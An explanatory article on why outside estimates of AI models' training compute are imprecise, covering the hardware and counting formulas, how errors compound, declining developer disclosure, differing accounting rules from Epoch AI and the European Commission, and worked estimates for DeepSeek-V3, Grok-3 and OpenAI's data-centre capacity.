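# Why training-compute estimates for AI models are imprecise: partial hardware details, benchmark scores, leaks and vague disclosures

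## What training compute is and why outsiders have to estimate it

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as single additions or multiplications. FLOP/s is a rate, the number of these operations a chip performs per second. Training OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. The largest training run known to Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks the AI industry, is the one for xAI's Grok 4. Epoch estimates that it took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than 1,500 times as much as GPT-3.

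Researchers want to know a model's training compute because it rises with the model's size, the amount of training data, the cost of the chips and, loosely, the model's capability. Most leading developers no longer publish it, so the figures in circulation for the best-known models are rough estimates by outsiders.

A language model is, mechanically, a very long list of numbers called parameters, and training is the process of adjusting them. In the first stage, pretraining, the developer's software has the model predict each token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text from the tokens before it, and adjusts the parameters slightly to improve later predictions. In the next stage, post-training, developers use example conversations, human ratings and reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs, to make the model follow instructions and to improve skills such as coding. The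 final training run is the training that directly produced the released model. Experiments and abandoned attempts also use compute, but they are counted separately.

### Two formulas

An analyst can get at the total from the machines or from the model. The hardware formula starts from the machines:

> training compute = chips × seconds × peak throughput × utilization

Chips is the number of processors in the run, and seconds is how long they ran. Peak throughput is the most FLOP/s one chip can reach in theory. It depends on the number format, because most AI chips calculate faster with 16-bit numbers than with more precise 32-bit ones. Utilization is the share of that peak the run achieved. It is well below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. Epoch AI gives 30–50% as typical for large runs.

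OpenAI disclosed only half of the inputs needed to estimate the training compute of ImageGPT, an image model it released in 2020. Its blog post said that the large version took roughly 2,500 V100-days, meaning 2,500 days of work by one V100, an Nvidia chip. That figure accounts for both the number of chips and the training time. OpenAI did not give the number format, so Epoch AI assumed 16-bit, in which a V100 peaks at 125 trillion FLOP/s. It also assumed a utilization of 30%. Multiplying these figures, with 86,400 seconds in a day, gives an estimate of 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

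The counting formula ignores the machines and counts the operations that the model requires:

> training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Active parameters are the ones a model uses to process each token. A dense model uses all of its parameters. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its many specialised blocks, so only the parameters on that path count. Training tokens include repeats, so a text that the developer runs through the model three times counts three times.

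The 6 is the approximate number of operations the chip performs per parameter for each token. Two come from making a prediction (the forward pass), when the chip multiplies each parameter by an incoming number and adds the result to a running sum. Learning from the error (the backward pass) takes about four more, because the chip has to calculate how each parameter contributed to the error and also carry the error back to the previous layer. The formula leaves out some smaller items, mainly the work of relating each token to earlier tokens in the same text, which grows with the length of the text.

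Meta's Llama Team (2024), in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, published everything the counting formula needs. Llama 3.1 405B is a dense model with 405 billion parameters, and Meta pretrained it on 15.6 trillion tokens. So:

> 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) = 3.79 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Meta's figure for the pretraining is 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The two figures agree to within Meta's rounding, but this is a weak check because Meta very likely got its figure by the same multiplication. The hardware details are at least consistent with it. Meta used up to 16,384 H100s (a later Nvidia chip) and reported about 400 trillion FLOP/s per chip at that scale, or 41% of peak. At that rate, the pretraining would take about 67 days without interruptions, which is plausible for a run of this size.

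Outsiders still usually use the counting formula when developers publish its inputs. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, applies it to every model in its comparison. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, for example, has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 36 trillion tokens, which works out to 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepMind's Chinchilla, from 2022, had 70 billion parameters but was trained on only 1.34 trillion tokens, which works out to 5.6 × 10²³ FLOP. Chinchilla used about a third of the compute despite having almost nine times the parameters, so a model's size is a poor guide to its training compute unless the amount of training data is also known.

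### Why the errors multiply

Both formulas multiply their inputs, so an error in any one input changes the estimate by the same factor. If an analyst's guess at the number of chips is double the true figure, the estimate is also doubled. If the guess at the duration is also 50% too high, the estimate is three times too high. Missing details can also cause large errors. MedBERT's developers reported that they trained the medical language model for one week on one V100 chip, but they didn't report the arithmetic precision or whether they used the chip's specialised matrix units. Epoch AI estimates that these omissions alone could change the result by a factor of four.

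Suppose an analyst knows the chip count to within a factor of 1.5, and the duration and the utilization each to within a factor of 1.3, and is unsure of the number format, which could move the peak throughput by a factor of 2. If all four guesses miss in the same direction, the estimate is off by 1.5 × 1.3 × 1.3 × 2, or about 5. That would be bad luck. If the errors are independent, some of them will usually cancel, and there is a standard way to allow for this. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

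> log(compute) = log(chips) + log(seconds) + log(peak throughput) + log(utilization)

Independent errors in a sum combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives a factor of about 2.4 for the four uncertainties above. Assuming independence is optimistic, because an analyst who takes the size of a cluster from an exaggerated press report may well take the training time from the same report.

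Analysts express the uncertainty in these estimates as factors or orders of magnitude (powers of ten) because percentages would be misleading. "Within a factor of 3" of 10²⁵ FLOP means between 3.3 × 10²⁴ and 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or from 67% below the estimate to 200% above it. A symmetrical range of plus or minus 200% would include negative compute, which is impossible. Epoch AI's confidence labels correspond to ranges from a factor of 3 to a factor of 31.

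An error of a factor of 3 has little effect on the long-run trend, since training compute differs by more than three orders of magnitude between GPT-3 and Grok 4. But it is too large for comparing rival models. Epoch AI estimates 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 3.6 × 10²⁵ for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both on thin evidence, so outsiders can't tell from those figures which model took more compute.

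### Who makes the estimates, and who relies on them

Most of the estimates people cite come from Epoch AI, which started in 2021 and keeps a public database of more than 3,700 models. Its staff enter the developer's own figure if there is one. Otherwise, they prefer to count operations, because they usually have to guess the utilization to use the hardware formula. If neither formula works, they estimate compute from the model's test scores.

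In *Tracking large-scale AI models*, Rahman, Owen and You (2024) tried to find every model trained with more than 10²³ FLOP, and missing information was already the main obstacle. They could support an estimate for 81 models. They listed another 86 that might be as large but lacked confirmed training details, including Anthropic's Claude 3 and OpenAI's video generator Sora, and ended by asking developers to report their compute.

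Many other people use this database. The *AI Index Report 2026*, the annual survey from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, draws its charts of training compute from it. The charts show compute still climbing, while reported parameter counts have stayed near one trillion for three years. The report attributes at least part of that plateau to large developers no longer reporting, so the estimates show a trend that the disclosed data no longer can. The report also finds that American models use more compute than Chinese ones, but warns that it cannot fully substantiate the recent comparison because the American developers have not reported their figures. Governments also have an interest in training compute, because the EU's AI Act attaches duties to models above a compute threshold.

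Because so many people use one database, a mistake in it spreads to their work. Two reports that give the same figure for GPT-4 may well rely on the same estimate.

### How little developers disclose

A few years ago, much of this estimation was unnecessary. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) could list the parameters, training tokens and training FLOP for GPT-3, Google's LaMDA, and DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla, including their smallest versions. Readers can check the FLOP figures against the parameter and token counts. For GPT-3, 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens give 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP, close to the listed 3.14 × 10²³.

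No such table can be made for their successors. Stanford HAI reports that several of the most resource-intensive recent models, including ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, were released without parameter counts, dataset sizes or training durations. Parameter count and dataset size are the inputs to the counting formula, and training duration is one of the inputs to the hardware formula.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed record of what companies disclose. It scored 13 companies on 100 kinds of disclosure, and the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Only IBM and the business-software company Writer disclosed the compute used in the final training run. On the nine items about compute, OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Midjourney scored zero. DeepSeek ranked third, disclosing four, including its training hardware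 and the length of the final run, so an outsider can at least start to apply the hardware formula.

Part of the fall from 58 to 40 comes from changes in how the index was compiled. Between the two editions, Wan and colleagues added 55 new items and tightened the wording of several old ones, and only 7 companies prepared their own reports, against 14 the year before. The compute items changed less than most, however, and at least one company clearly became less open about compute. AI21 Labs reported its training compute as 6.00 × 10²³ FLOP in 2024 but withheld it in 2025. Disclosure was far from complete before then, too. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* lists training compute among the subjects on which the whole industry is "systemically opaque", and says that many of these have been so for three years running.

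Wan and colleagues observe that developers disclose the least about the models thought to use the most compute. They had to rank the models using Epoch AI's compute estimates because there was no other source. Epoch AI's own list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP, which runs to about mid-2025, shows a similar pattern. Of its 33 entries, 19 come from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and Epoch AI rates none of those 19 estimates as high-precision. For eight of the 19, it gives no number, only the judgement that they probably belong on the list.

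Developers seldom explain why they withhold compute figures, but when they do, they cite competition. When OpenAI released measurements of how well its pretrained models predict text, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that publication "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand", as quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Pachocki thought shared safety standards were worth that drawback. He was writing about prediction scores, but a compute figure would help a rival in much the same way. Wan and colleagues, writing from outside these companies, similarly suggest that companies that have spent heavily on computing infrastructure may regard it as a core advantage and deliberately keep quiet about it.

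Competition can't fully explain the difference, because IBM and Writer also compete and both scored full marks on compute. Wan and colleagues conclude that much of the difference comes from company choice. That seems right, though the choice is surely easier for some companies. IBM put the entire cost of its Granite 3 8B model at about $10 million, and a company training at that scale reveals little about frontier models by disclosing such figures.

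### What outsiders have to work with

For the models that people most want to compare, analysts are left with four kinds of evidence, all incomplete. Partial hardware information, such as a chip count without a training time, gives them some of the terms in the hardware formula, and they have to guess the rest. Developers also make vague statements. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's to train", which analysts can convert to FLOP only by assuming a price for computing time. Leaks and second-hand reports provide figures that the developer has not confirmed, and Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 relies on such reports for both the hardware and the training time. As a last resort, analysts use benchmark scores and assume that a model needed about as much compute as models with similar scores and known compute totals.

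## Deciding which computation the estimate covers

Before turning this evidence into a number, an analyst has to decide which computation to count. Two analysts with the same facts about a model can publish totals that differ several-fold because one includes work that the other leaves out. Totals can also differ by a factor of two depending on how operations are counted. Chips usually do a multiplication and an addition as one step, and some papers count the pair as one operation. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to its database, counts the pair as two, as is usual when stating a chip's peak throughput.

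### Two sets of rules

The database counts a model's pretraining plus the pretraining of any existing model the developer built into it. Fine-tuning (training a pretrained model further for a narrower purpose) goes in a separate column. But in an article its staff wrote with contributors from Google DeepMind, Epoch AI describes its estimates as the sum of pretraining and post-training compute, excluding side work such as generating training data. The two descriptions give different totals for a model with a lot of post-training, so anyone quoting a figure from the database should check what that entry includes.

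The EU's AI Act identifies the most powerful models partly by their "cumulative" training compute. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how developers should calculate it. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission intends to base its enforcement on them. Under the guidelines, developers should include all the computation that contributed to the model's capabilities, with listed exceptions.

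The table compares the two sets of rules. A teacher model is a larger model whose outputs the developer uses to train the model in question. Synthetic data is training data that a model generated. A reward model is a separate model that scores answers during reinforcement learning.

| Computation | Epoch AI | European Commission, cumulative total |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, including a reused base model | Included | Included |
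| Post-training | In the total or in a separate column | Included |
| Training a teacher model | Left out | Left out |
| Generating synthetic data | Left out | Included unless the data is public |
| Training a reward model | Left out | Left out |
| Experiments | Left out | Left out if they only taught the staff something |

Both organisations count every operation equally, whatever its number format. For general-purpose models outside the high-risk class, the European Commission also has a narrower total, which covers only computation that directly contributes to updating the parameters. A model trained on private synthetic data can therefore have two different totals under the Commission's guidelines.

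Developers may use any estimation method as long as they judge the result accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. A reported 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP allows for a true value between 3.5 × 10²⁵ and 6.5 × 10²⁵. This margin is far narrower than the factor of 3 that Epoch AI gives for its most confident estimates, but developers have records that outsiders lack.

A single choice about what to count can change an estimate by as much as the whole margin of error. To save memory, training software often discards the intermediate results of the forward pass and calculates them again during the backward pass. Repeating the entire forward pass raises the work from 6 operations per parameter per token to 8, an increase of a third. The European Commission lets developers leave this repeated work out of their estimates.

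### Reused base models and later versions

Developers often release several models from one pretraining run. SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm, says OpenAI used GPT-4o's base model for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series. Epoch AI thinks this is likely for o1 but not certain.

If SemiAnalysis is right, o1, o3 and GPT-5 all depend on GPT-4o's pretraining, so each model's total should include it. But adding those totals to GPT-4o's own would overstate how much compute OpenAI used, because the same pretraining would be counted four times. Based on Epoch AI's estimate of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4o, the sum would include about 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP of pretraining.

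Epoch AI tries to avoid this kind of repetition in its list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP by not counting variants of one large model separately. For example, fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 405B don't get their own entries. But the list has separate entries for GPT-4o, o1 and o3, which seems inconsistent with that rule if all three share a base model.

Under the European Commission's guidelines, everything a developer does to a model after the large pretraining run counts as part of the same model, even after release. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the guidelines with an earlier draft, notes that under the draft a company could have created a new model by fine-tuning its own. In the final version, only another company's changes can create a new model, and as a guideline they do so if they use more than a third of the original model's compute. Read literally, the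 guidelines would make GPT-4o, o1, o3 and GPT-5 a single model if SemiAnalysis is right that they share a base.

### Teacher models and synthetic data

In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger teacher, which can give the student more capability per FLOP than ordinary pretraining. A full estimate would count the compute used to train the student, train the teacher, and run the teacher to produce the outputs the student learns from. DistilBERT, an early example that Epoch AI cites, kept 97% of its teacher BERT's capabilities with about 3% of BERT's training compute. Including BERT's training would make DistilBERT's total about 34 times as large.

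In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) use the term "distillation loophole" for leaving out the teacher model's training, which can make an expensive project look cheap. Their example is the widely quoted $6 million budget for DeepSeek-V3, which did not cover the training of R1, a stronger DeepSeek model from which V3 was partly distilled. They propose that developers count everything they spend to produce the final system, except for free public resources and work that only reduces risks to society. The Commission's draft guidelines counted teacher models, as the paper notes, but the final guidelines exclude the teacher's training.

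Excluding the teacher's training compute from a distilled model's total avoids counting the same training run repeatedly, since one teacher can train many students. But the total is then a weaker indicator of the model's capability, which is what regulators usually want to judge from it.

*Keep the Future Human* (2023) has the broadest rule, under which training compute includes every computation that could have changed the finished model, such as preparing its data. If another model produced some of that data, that model's training counts too, and so on back to the point where a person significantly changed the input. Developers rarely keep the records needed to calculate this total, and outsiders cannot calculate it.

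Outsiders often don't know whether a model had a teacher. Meta said that it distilled the smaller Llama 4 models from a larger one, Behemoth, for which Epoch AI has a preliminary estimate of 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Dario Amodei said that training Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not involve any larger or more expensive model, so its estimate doesn't depend on whether analysts count a teacher's computation. Few other leading models come with such a statement.

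Generating synthetic data usually adds less compute than training the teacher model does, but the amount can still be significant. Microsoft used GPT-4o to generate much of the training data for its small model phi-4. Epoch AI puts the compute for this at about 25% of phi-4's pretraining budget, and calls phi-4 a relatively extreme case. Developers also use models to filter data and to build practice tasks for other models, as Moonshot AI did for Kimi K2, and it's less clear how to count that compute.

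The European Commission counts the compute used to generate private synthetic data toward a model's training compute, even for data the developer discards. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. Developers don't have to count the compute used to generate public synthetic data, because they may be unable to tell that data apart from other public data.

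### Experiments and failed runs

Before a large training run, developers train many smaller models to test their methods. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) estimates that the total compute used to develop a model is 1.2 to 4 times that of the final training run, with a median of 2.2. The evidence is patchy. The smaller versions of GPT-3 took 4.5 × 10²² FLOP, or about 14% as much as the largest one, but this is only a minimum for the project's additional compute. The developers of Meta's OPT-175B put their total cost at roughly twice that of their largest run.

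The ratio may well be higher now. Epoch AI concludes from press reports that OpenAI used most of its 2024 compute for experiments, rather than for final training runs or serving users. If so, experiments and final runs together used more than twice as much compute as the final runs alone.

Epoch AI and the Commission both leave out experiments run only to gain knowledge. Failed parts of the final run are harder to separate. If a run crashes and the developer restarts it from a copy saved a day earlier, the chips do that day's work twice. An analyst who multiplies chips by elapsed time counts both days, while one who multiplies parameters by training tokens counts only the day that contributed to the final model.

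### Reinforcement learning as an unknown share

Until 2024, including or omitting post-training hardly changed an estimate. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) describes fine-tuning compute as small compared with pretraining compute and gives only one exception, a small robotics model called Swift. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) gives 100 to 1 as the typical ratio of pretraining to post-training compute for language models of that period, so leaving out post-training would have lowered the total by about 1%.

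This changed around September 2024 with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Developers train them with large amounts of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts each problem many times. Epoch AI estimates that this let developers cut pretraining compute roughly tenfold without losing performance, though it calls the number a rough illustration based on limited data.

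Reinforcement learning also makes the operation count less certain. Generating an attempt takes about 2 operations per parameter for each token, and learning from it takes about 6 more. If the developer uses only one attempt in four for learning, each token used for learning requires 4 × 2 + 6 = 14 operations per parameter. An analyst who applies the usual factor of 6 to those tokens counts less than half of the operations.

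OpenAI's GPT-5 shows how much it can matter which computation an estimate counts. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 very likely took less training compute than GPT-4.5, which would make it the first GPT model to use less than its predecessor. Epoch AI's explanation is that OpenAI could gain more by expanding post-training on a smaller model. For example, if GPT-4.5 took $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training, OpenAI could have used new post-training methods to match it with $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training. Applying those methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have required more experiments and more post-training data, and OpenAI was under pressure from competitors to release a model soon.

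That comparison covers only the final training runs. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute than GPT-4.5 if experiments are counted too, which reverses the order. The evidence for this is weaker, because it rests on press projections of a rise in OpenAI's spending on research compute from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. Those projections cover the whole company, which was also working on other models.

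Epoch AI gives no specific training-compute estimate for o1 and o3 because it can't infer one from the test scores of models that use extra compute when answering. It still lists both as probably above 10²⁵ FLOP, since OpenAI likely built them on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o.

The few available clues about the reinforcement-learning share differ widely:

- For the version of o1 that reasons longest, Epoch AI guesses less than 10% of GPT-4o's pretraining compute.
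- For DeepSeek's R1-Zero, it gives a fifth of the base model's pretraining compute. That was enough to raise the model's score on a mathematics competition from 10% to 71%.
- For Composer 1.5, a coding model from the software company Cursor, the share was above 100%, according to Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), a company blog post that cites Cursor's own disclosure.

These models differ in size and purpose, so the figures don't show a trend. But Epoch AI also estimated in 2025 that compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, while compute for pretraining was growing four to five times a year. From a share of 10%, one tenfold increase would bring reinforcement learning level with pretraining. Growth that fast can't continue for long after that, because each further increase would require much more total compute.

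xAI's Grok 4 is the best-known case of a large share. xAI said that it used ten times as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as for Grok 3, as Palazzolo reported in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*. That gives no absolute amount without a figure for Grok 3. TBPN Digest's *Grok 4 launches at the AI frontier* (2025) adds that xAI spent equally on reinforcement learning and pretraining.

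"Equally" could refer to chip time or to FLOP. Chips generating attempts spend more of their time waiting for data from memory, so reinforcement learning has lower utilization than pretraining. In a comparison of training and research spending, Epoch AI assumes a utilization of 15–35% for pretraining and 5–20% for reinforcement learning. At the midpoints of these ranges, equal chip time would give reinforcement learning half as many FLOP as pretraining, or a third of Grok 4's total instead of half. Epoch AI's estimate of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for the whole model doesn't show which meaning is correct, since it rests largely on public statements from xAI that Epoch AI calls "often vague".

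### The same model under different rules

Take a hypothetical model whose pretraining took 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer also used reinforcement learning, and trained the model partly on the outputs of a teacher that had itself taken 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. An analyst who counts only pretraining publishes 5 × 10²⁵. The other possible totals depend on the amount of reinforcement learning and on whether the teacher's training counts:

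| Reinforcement learning, as a share of pretraining | Total without the teacher | Total with the teacher |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.25 × 10²⁵ | 2.53 × 10²⁶ |
| 50% | 7.5 × 10²⁵ | 2.75 × 10²⁶ |
| 100% | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | 3.0 × 10²⁶ |

The highest total is six times the pretraining figure. Most of that gap comes from including the teacher's compute, which multiplies the total by 3 to 5. Not knowing the reinforcement-learning share adds less uncertainty. An analyst who leaves out the teacher and knows only that the share lies between 5% and 100% could publish 7.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and be wrong by at most a factor of 1.4.

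The Commission's cumulative total would fall between the two columns. The developer would leave out the compute used to train the teacher but include the compute used to generate the data if the data is private. Suppose the teacher has 1 trillion active parameters and generated 5 trillion tokens. At 2 operations per parameter per token, generating them adds 10²⁵ FLOP, which raises the total in the 50% case from 7.5 × 10²⁵ to 8.5 × 10²⁵.

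## Estimating from partial hardware information

Once an analyst has decided which computation to count, the hard part of using the hardware formula is finding its inputs. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* took the training time, chip type, number of chips and utilization for 276 models from their original publications "where possible". That is no longer possible for most leading models, so analysts piece together developers' remarks, press reports, satellite images and typical values from other training runs.

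### Chips and running time

The type of chip matters because it sets the peak throughput. When a developer doesn't name the chip, Epoch AI guesses it from the company and the year. A Google model, for example, probably ran on whichever generation of TPUs (Google's own AI chips) the company had at the time. Each generation is much faster than the last, so a wrong guess can make the estimate much too high or too low. Nvidia's H100 peaks at about 990 trillion FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, and the newer B300 at 2,250 trillion, so mistaking one for the other changes the estimate by a factor of 2.3. Nvidia's specification sheets can also mislead, because they often give a peak that the chip reaches only when half the numbers in a matrix are zeros. That figure is twice the "dense" peak that applies to most training.

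A training run may use only some of the chips in a cluster that a company has announced. Meta announced two clusters of 24,000 H100s each in 2024, and trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 16,000, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). An analyst who assumed that the run used one whole cluster would have overestimated its compute by a factor of 1.5, or by a factor of 3 if they assumed it used both.

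Developers publish the running time less often. Analysts can usually bound it, because a run can't start before the chips are working or finish after the model's release. But these bounds can leave months of uncertainty, since the developer also needs time for post-training and safety tests before release. For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI used a range of 90 to 165 days, which alone spans nearly a factor of 2.

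An analyst needs neither figure when the developer publishes their product, the chip-time, as OpenAI did with ImageGPT's 2,500 V100-days.

### Number format and utilization

Even a developer who gives the chip-time may not mention the number format. Analysts then infer it from the training date. Epoch AI notes that developers typically used 32-bit numbers before 2019, and it assumed 16-bit for ImageGPT because a major company trained it in 2020. The date is now less reliable because some developers do part of their training in 8-bit. An H100's 8-bit peak is 1,979 trillion FLOP/s, twice its 16-bit peak, so assuming 8-bit instead of 16-bit can double an estimate.

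For MedBERT, the chip-time is not in doubt, but the number format and the use of the V100's matrix units are. With 16-bit numbers, the matrix units and 30% utilization, its week of training took:

> 1 × 604,800 seconds × (1.25 × 10¹⁴) × 0.3 = 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

Other choices could lower this by a factor of four, to 5.7 × 10¹⁸. Epoch AI therefore treats such an estimate as accurate to within a factor of 10, or within a factor of 3 if only the utilization is missing.

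Developers nearly always leave out the utilization. Epoch AI's estimate of 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP for ImageGPT assumes 30%, the bottom of the typical 30–50% range. The estimate would be 1.1 × 10²² FLOP at 40% and 1.4 × 10²² at 50%. If the true utilization is within that range, an analyst who assumes 40% will overestimate the compute by at most a third or underestimate it by at most a fifth.

Utilization can be much lower than an outsider would assume. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a language model whose pretraining on B300s settled at 21% utilization, even after the developers had optimized their software. The average over all of pretraining was only 18%, because the system ran slowly for a while after each restart. An outsider who knew the chip-time and assumed 40% would have overestimated the compute by a factor of 2.2. Newer chips may make this kind of error more common, because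 a chip with faster arithmetic spends a larger share of its time waiting for data unless its memory and network connections speed up by as much.

Developers also measure utilization in more than one way. Beam's developers left out operations that the software repeated to save memory. Counting them could have raised the figure by up to a third. Analysts need the figure without the repeats to compare the result with the counting formula.

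### Checking the two formulas against each other

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, published enough about DeepSeek-V3 for outsiders to apply both formulas to the same run. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), pretraining took 2.664 million H800-hours. The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, with slower connections between chips but the same peak throughput for this kind of work. The model has 37 billion active parameters and DeepSeek pretrained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the counting formula gives:

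> 6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³) = 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The chips ran for a total of 9.6 billion chip-seconds. Dividing the operations by that time gives 343 trillion FLOP/s per chip, which is 35% of the H800's 16-bit peak and well within the typical range. But DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in 8-bit, and 343 trillion is only 17% of the 8-bit peak. Because the run mixed the two formats, neither percentage describes it exactly.

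Suppose DeepSeek had published only the chip-hours. An analyst who assumed 16-bit arithmetic and 40% utilization would have estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 15% above the counting formula's result. An analyst who knew about the 8-bit arithmetic but still assumed 40% utilization would have estimated 7.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 2.3 times the formula's result. An analyst who uses the 8-bit peak therefore has to assume lower utilization. The typical range of 30–50% seems to describe 16-bit training, and there is much less public evidence about the utilization developers achieve in 8-bit training.

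The counting formula itself adds a smaller error for DeepSeek-V3. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng et al., 2025) puts the training compute at about 250 billion FLOP per token for text 4,096 tokens long, while six times the active parameters is only 222 billion. Most of the difference is probably the work of relating tokens to each other, which the formula leaves out. For Llama 3.1 405B, the paper gives 2,448 billion, less than 1% above the formula's result. The omission matters more for a mixture-of-experts model because it uses so few of its parameters for each token that the omitted work is a larger share of the total.

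By DeepSeek's own count, pretraining took 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which raises utilization to 39% of the 16-bit peak or 19% of the 8-bit peak. The two formulas therefore agree to within about 15%, as long as the analyst uses the 16-bit peak. This agreement is much closer than outsiders can usually expect, because DeepSeek disclosed the chip-hours.

Even those hours may not have been measured directly. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* also gives a rate of 180,000 chip-hours per trillion tokens, and multiplying this by 14.8 trillion tokens gives exactly 2.664 million chip-hours. DeepSeek may well have calculated the total from a typical rate, in which case it would leave out time lost to interruptions. The effect is probably small, because DeepSeek says it never had to go back to an earlier copy of the model. The later stages also add little. Extending the length of text the model can handle took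 119,000 chip-hours, and post-training took 5,000.

### Grok-3: two stated inputs and three assumed ones

Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok-3 took 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and labels the estimate high-precision. It based the estimate on the training time, the available hardware, and public statements by xAI and its owner, Elon Musk.

On 2 September 2024, Musk posted that xAI had just brought Colossus, a cluster of 100,000 H100s in Memphis, online and that it would double in size within a few months, Fortune (2024) reported. xAI did not respond to Fortune's questions, so Musk was the only source for the chip count. He later said that Grok-3's pretraining had used 100,000 H100s and ten times as much compute as Grok-2's, according to Tom's Hardware. xAI presented Grok-3 on 17 February 2025, 168 days after Musk's post.

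| Input | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Chip type | H100 | Musk's statements |
| Number of chips | 100,000 | Musk's statements |
| Running time | Up to about 168 days | Inference from the two dates |
| Number format | 16-bit, with a peak of 990 trillion FLOP/s | Assumption |
| Utilization | 30–50% | Assumption based on other runs |

At 40% utilization, 100,000 H100s perform about 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP a day, so they would need 135 days to reach Epoch AI's figure. They would need 108 days at 50% utilization and 179 days at 30%, which is longer than the time between the two dates. At 30%, the estimate would therefore be too high unless xAI started on part of the cluster before September or added chips during the run. Both are possible, given how quickly Colossus was growing.

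A run of 90 days at 30% utilization would have taken 2.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and one of 168 days at 50% would have taken 7.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Both of these fairly extreme cases are within a factor of 2 of Epoch AI's estimate, so it is reasonable to call the estimate high-precision if Musk's chip count is right and most of the cluster was used for Grok-3.

Musk's comparison with Grok-2 gives a lower number. Epoch AI puts Grok-2 at 3.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and ten times that is 3 × 10²⁶, about a third less than Epoch AI's figure for Grok-3. The two numbers may still be consistent, because Musk's ratio was a round number that covered only pretraining, and Epoch AI's figure for Grok-2 is itself an estimate from the same kind of evidence.

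Epoch AI estimated that Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours by starting from what it knew about Grok-3 and making assumptions about how much xAI had scaled up, so any error in the Grok-3 inputs carries over. Dividing Epoch AI's total of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP by those hours gives about 565 trillion FLOP/s per chip. That would be 57% of the 16-bit peak, which is unusually high, or 29% of the 8-bit peak, which is higher than DeepSeek managed. This suggests that the FLOP total may be somewhat too high or the chip-hours somewhat too low. The same division is a useful test of any published estimate that includes both chip-hours and FLOP.

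### From electricity to chips

For many models, outsiders don't know which cluster the developer used. They may still know something about the company's total computing hardware, and can try to estimate how much of it a single training run used. They usually start with power capacity, which is hard to hide and which companies sometimes boast about.

OpenAI has disclosed that its data centres had 0.2 gigawatts (GW) of capacity at the end of 2023 and 0.6 GW at the end of 2024, and it estimated 1.9 GW for the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts these to about 103,000, 386,000 and 1.74 million H100-equivalents. This unit allows different chips to be added together by counting a chip with 2.5 times the peak throughput of an H100 as 2.5. Epoch AI uses peak 8-bit throughput, so the totals reflect the chips' theoretical maximum rather than the throughput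 they achieve in training.

Epoch AI's conversion depends on whether the gigawatts refer to power for the computing equipment alone or for the whole site, including cooling. Epoch AI puts a 90% probability on the equipment alone. If OpenAI meant the whole site, the power left for computing would be lower by a factor of 1.1 to 1.7.

The next step is to divide the total power capacity by the power per chip. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, but its share of the server and other equipment brings the total to about 1,450 watts. A GB200, one of Nvidia's newer chips, takes about 2,090 watts on the same basis but has the computing power of 2.53 H100s. OpenAI's 1.9 GW could therefore have powered 1.3 million H100s, or enough GB200s to match 2.3 million H100s. Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI's purchases each year matched the mix of chips Nvidia was selling, with a delay of up to six months for installation.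 The shift to newer chips is why OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled each year while its electricity capacity only tripled.

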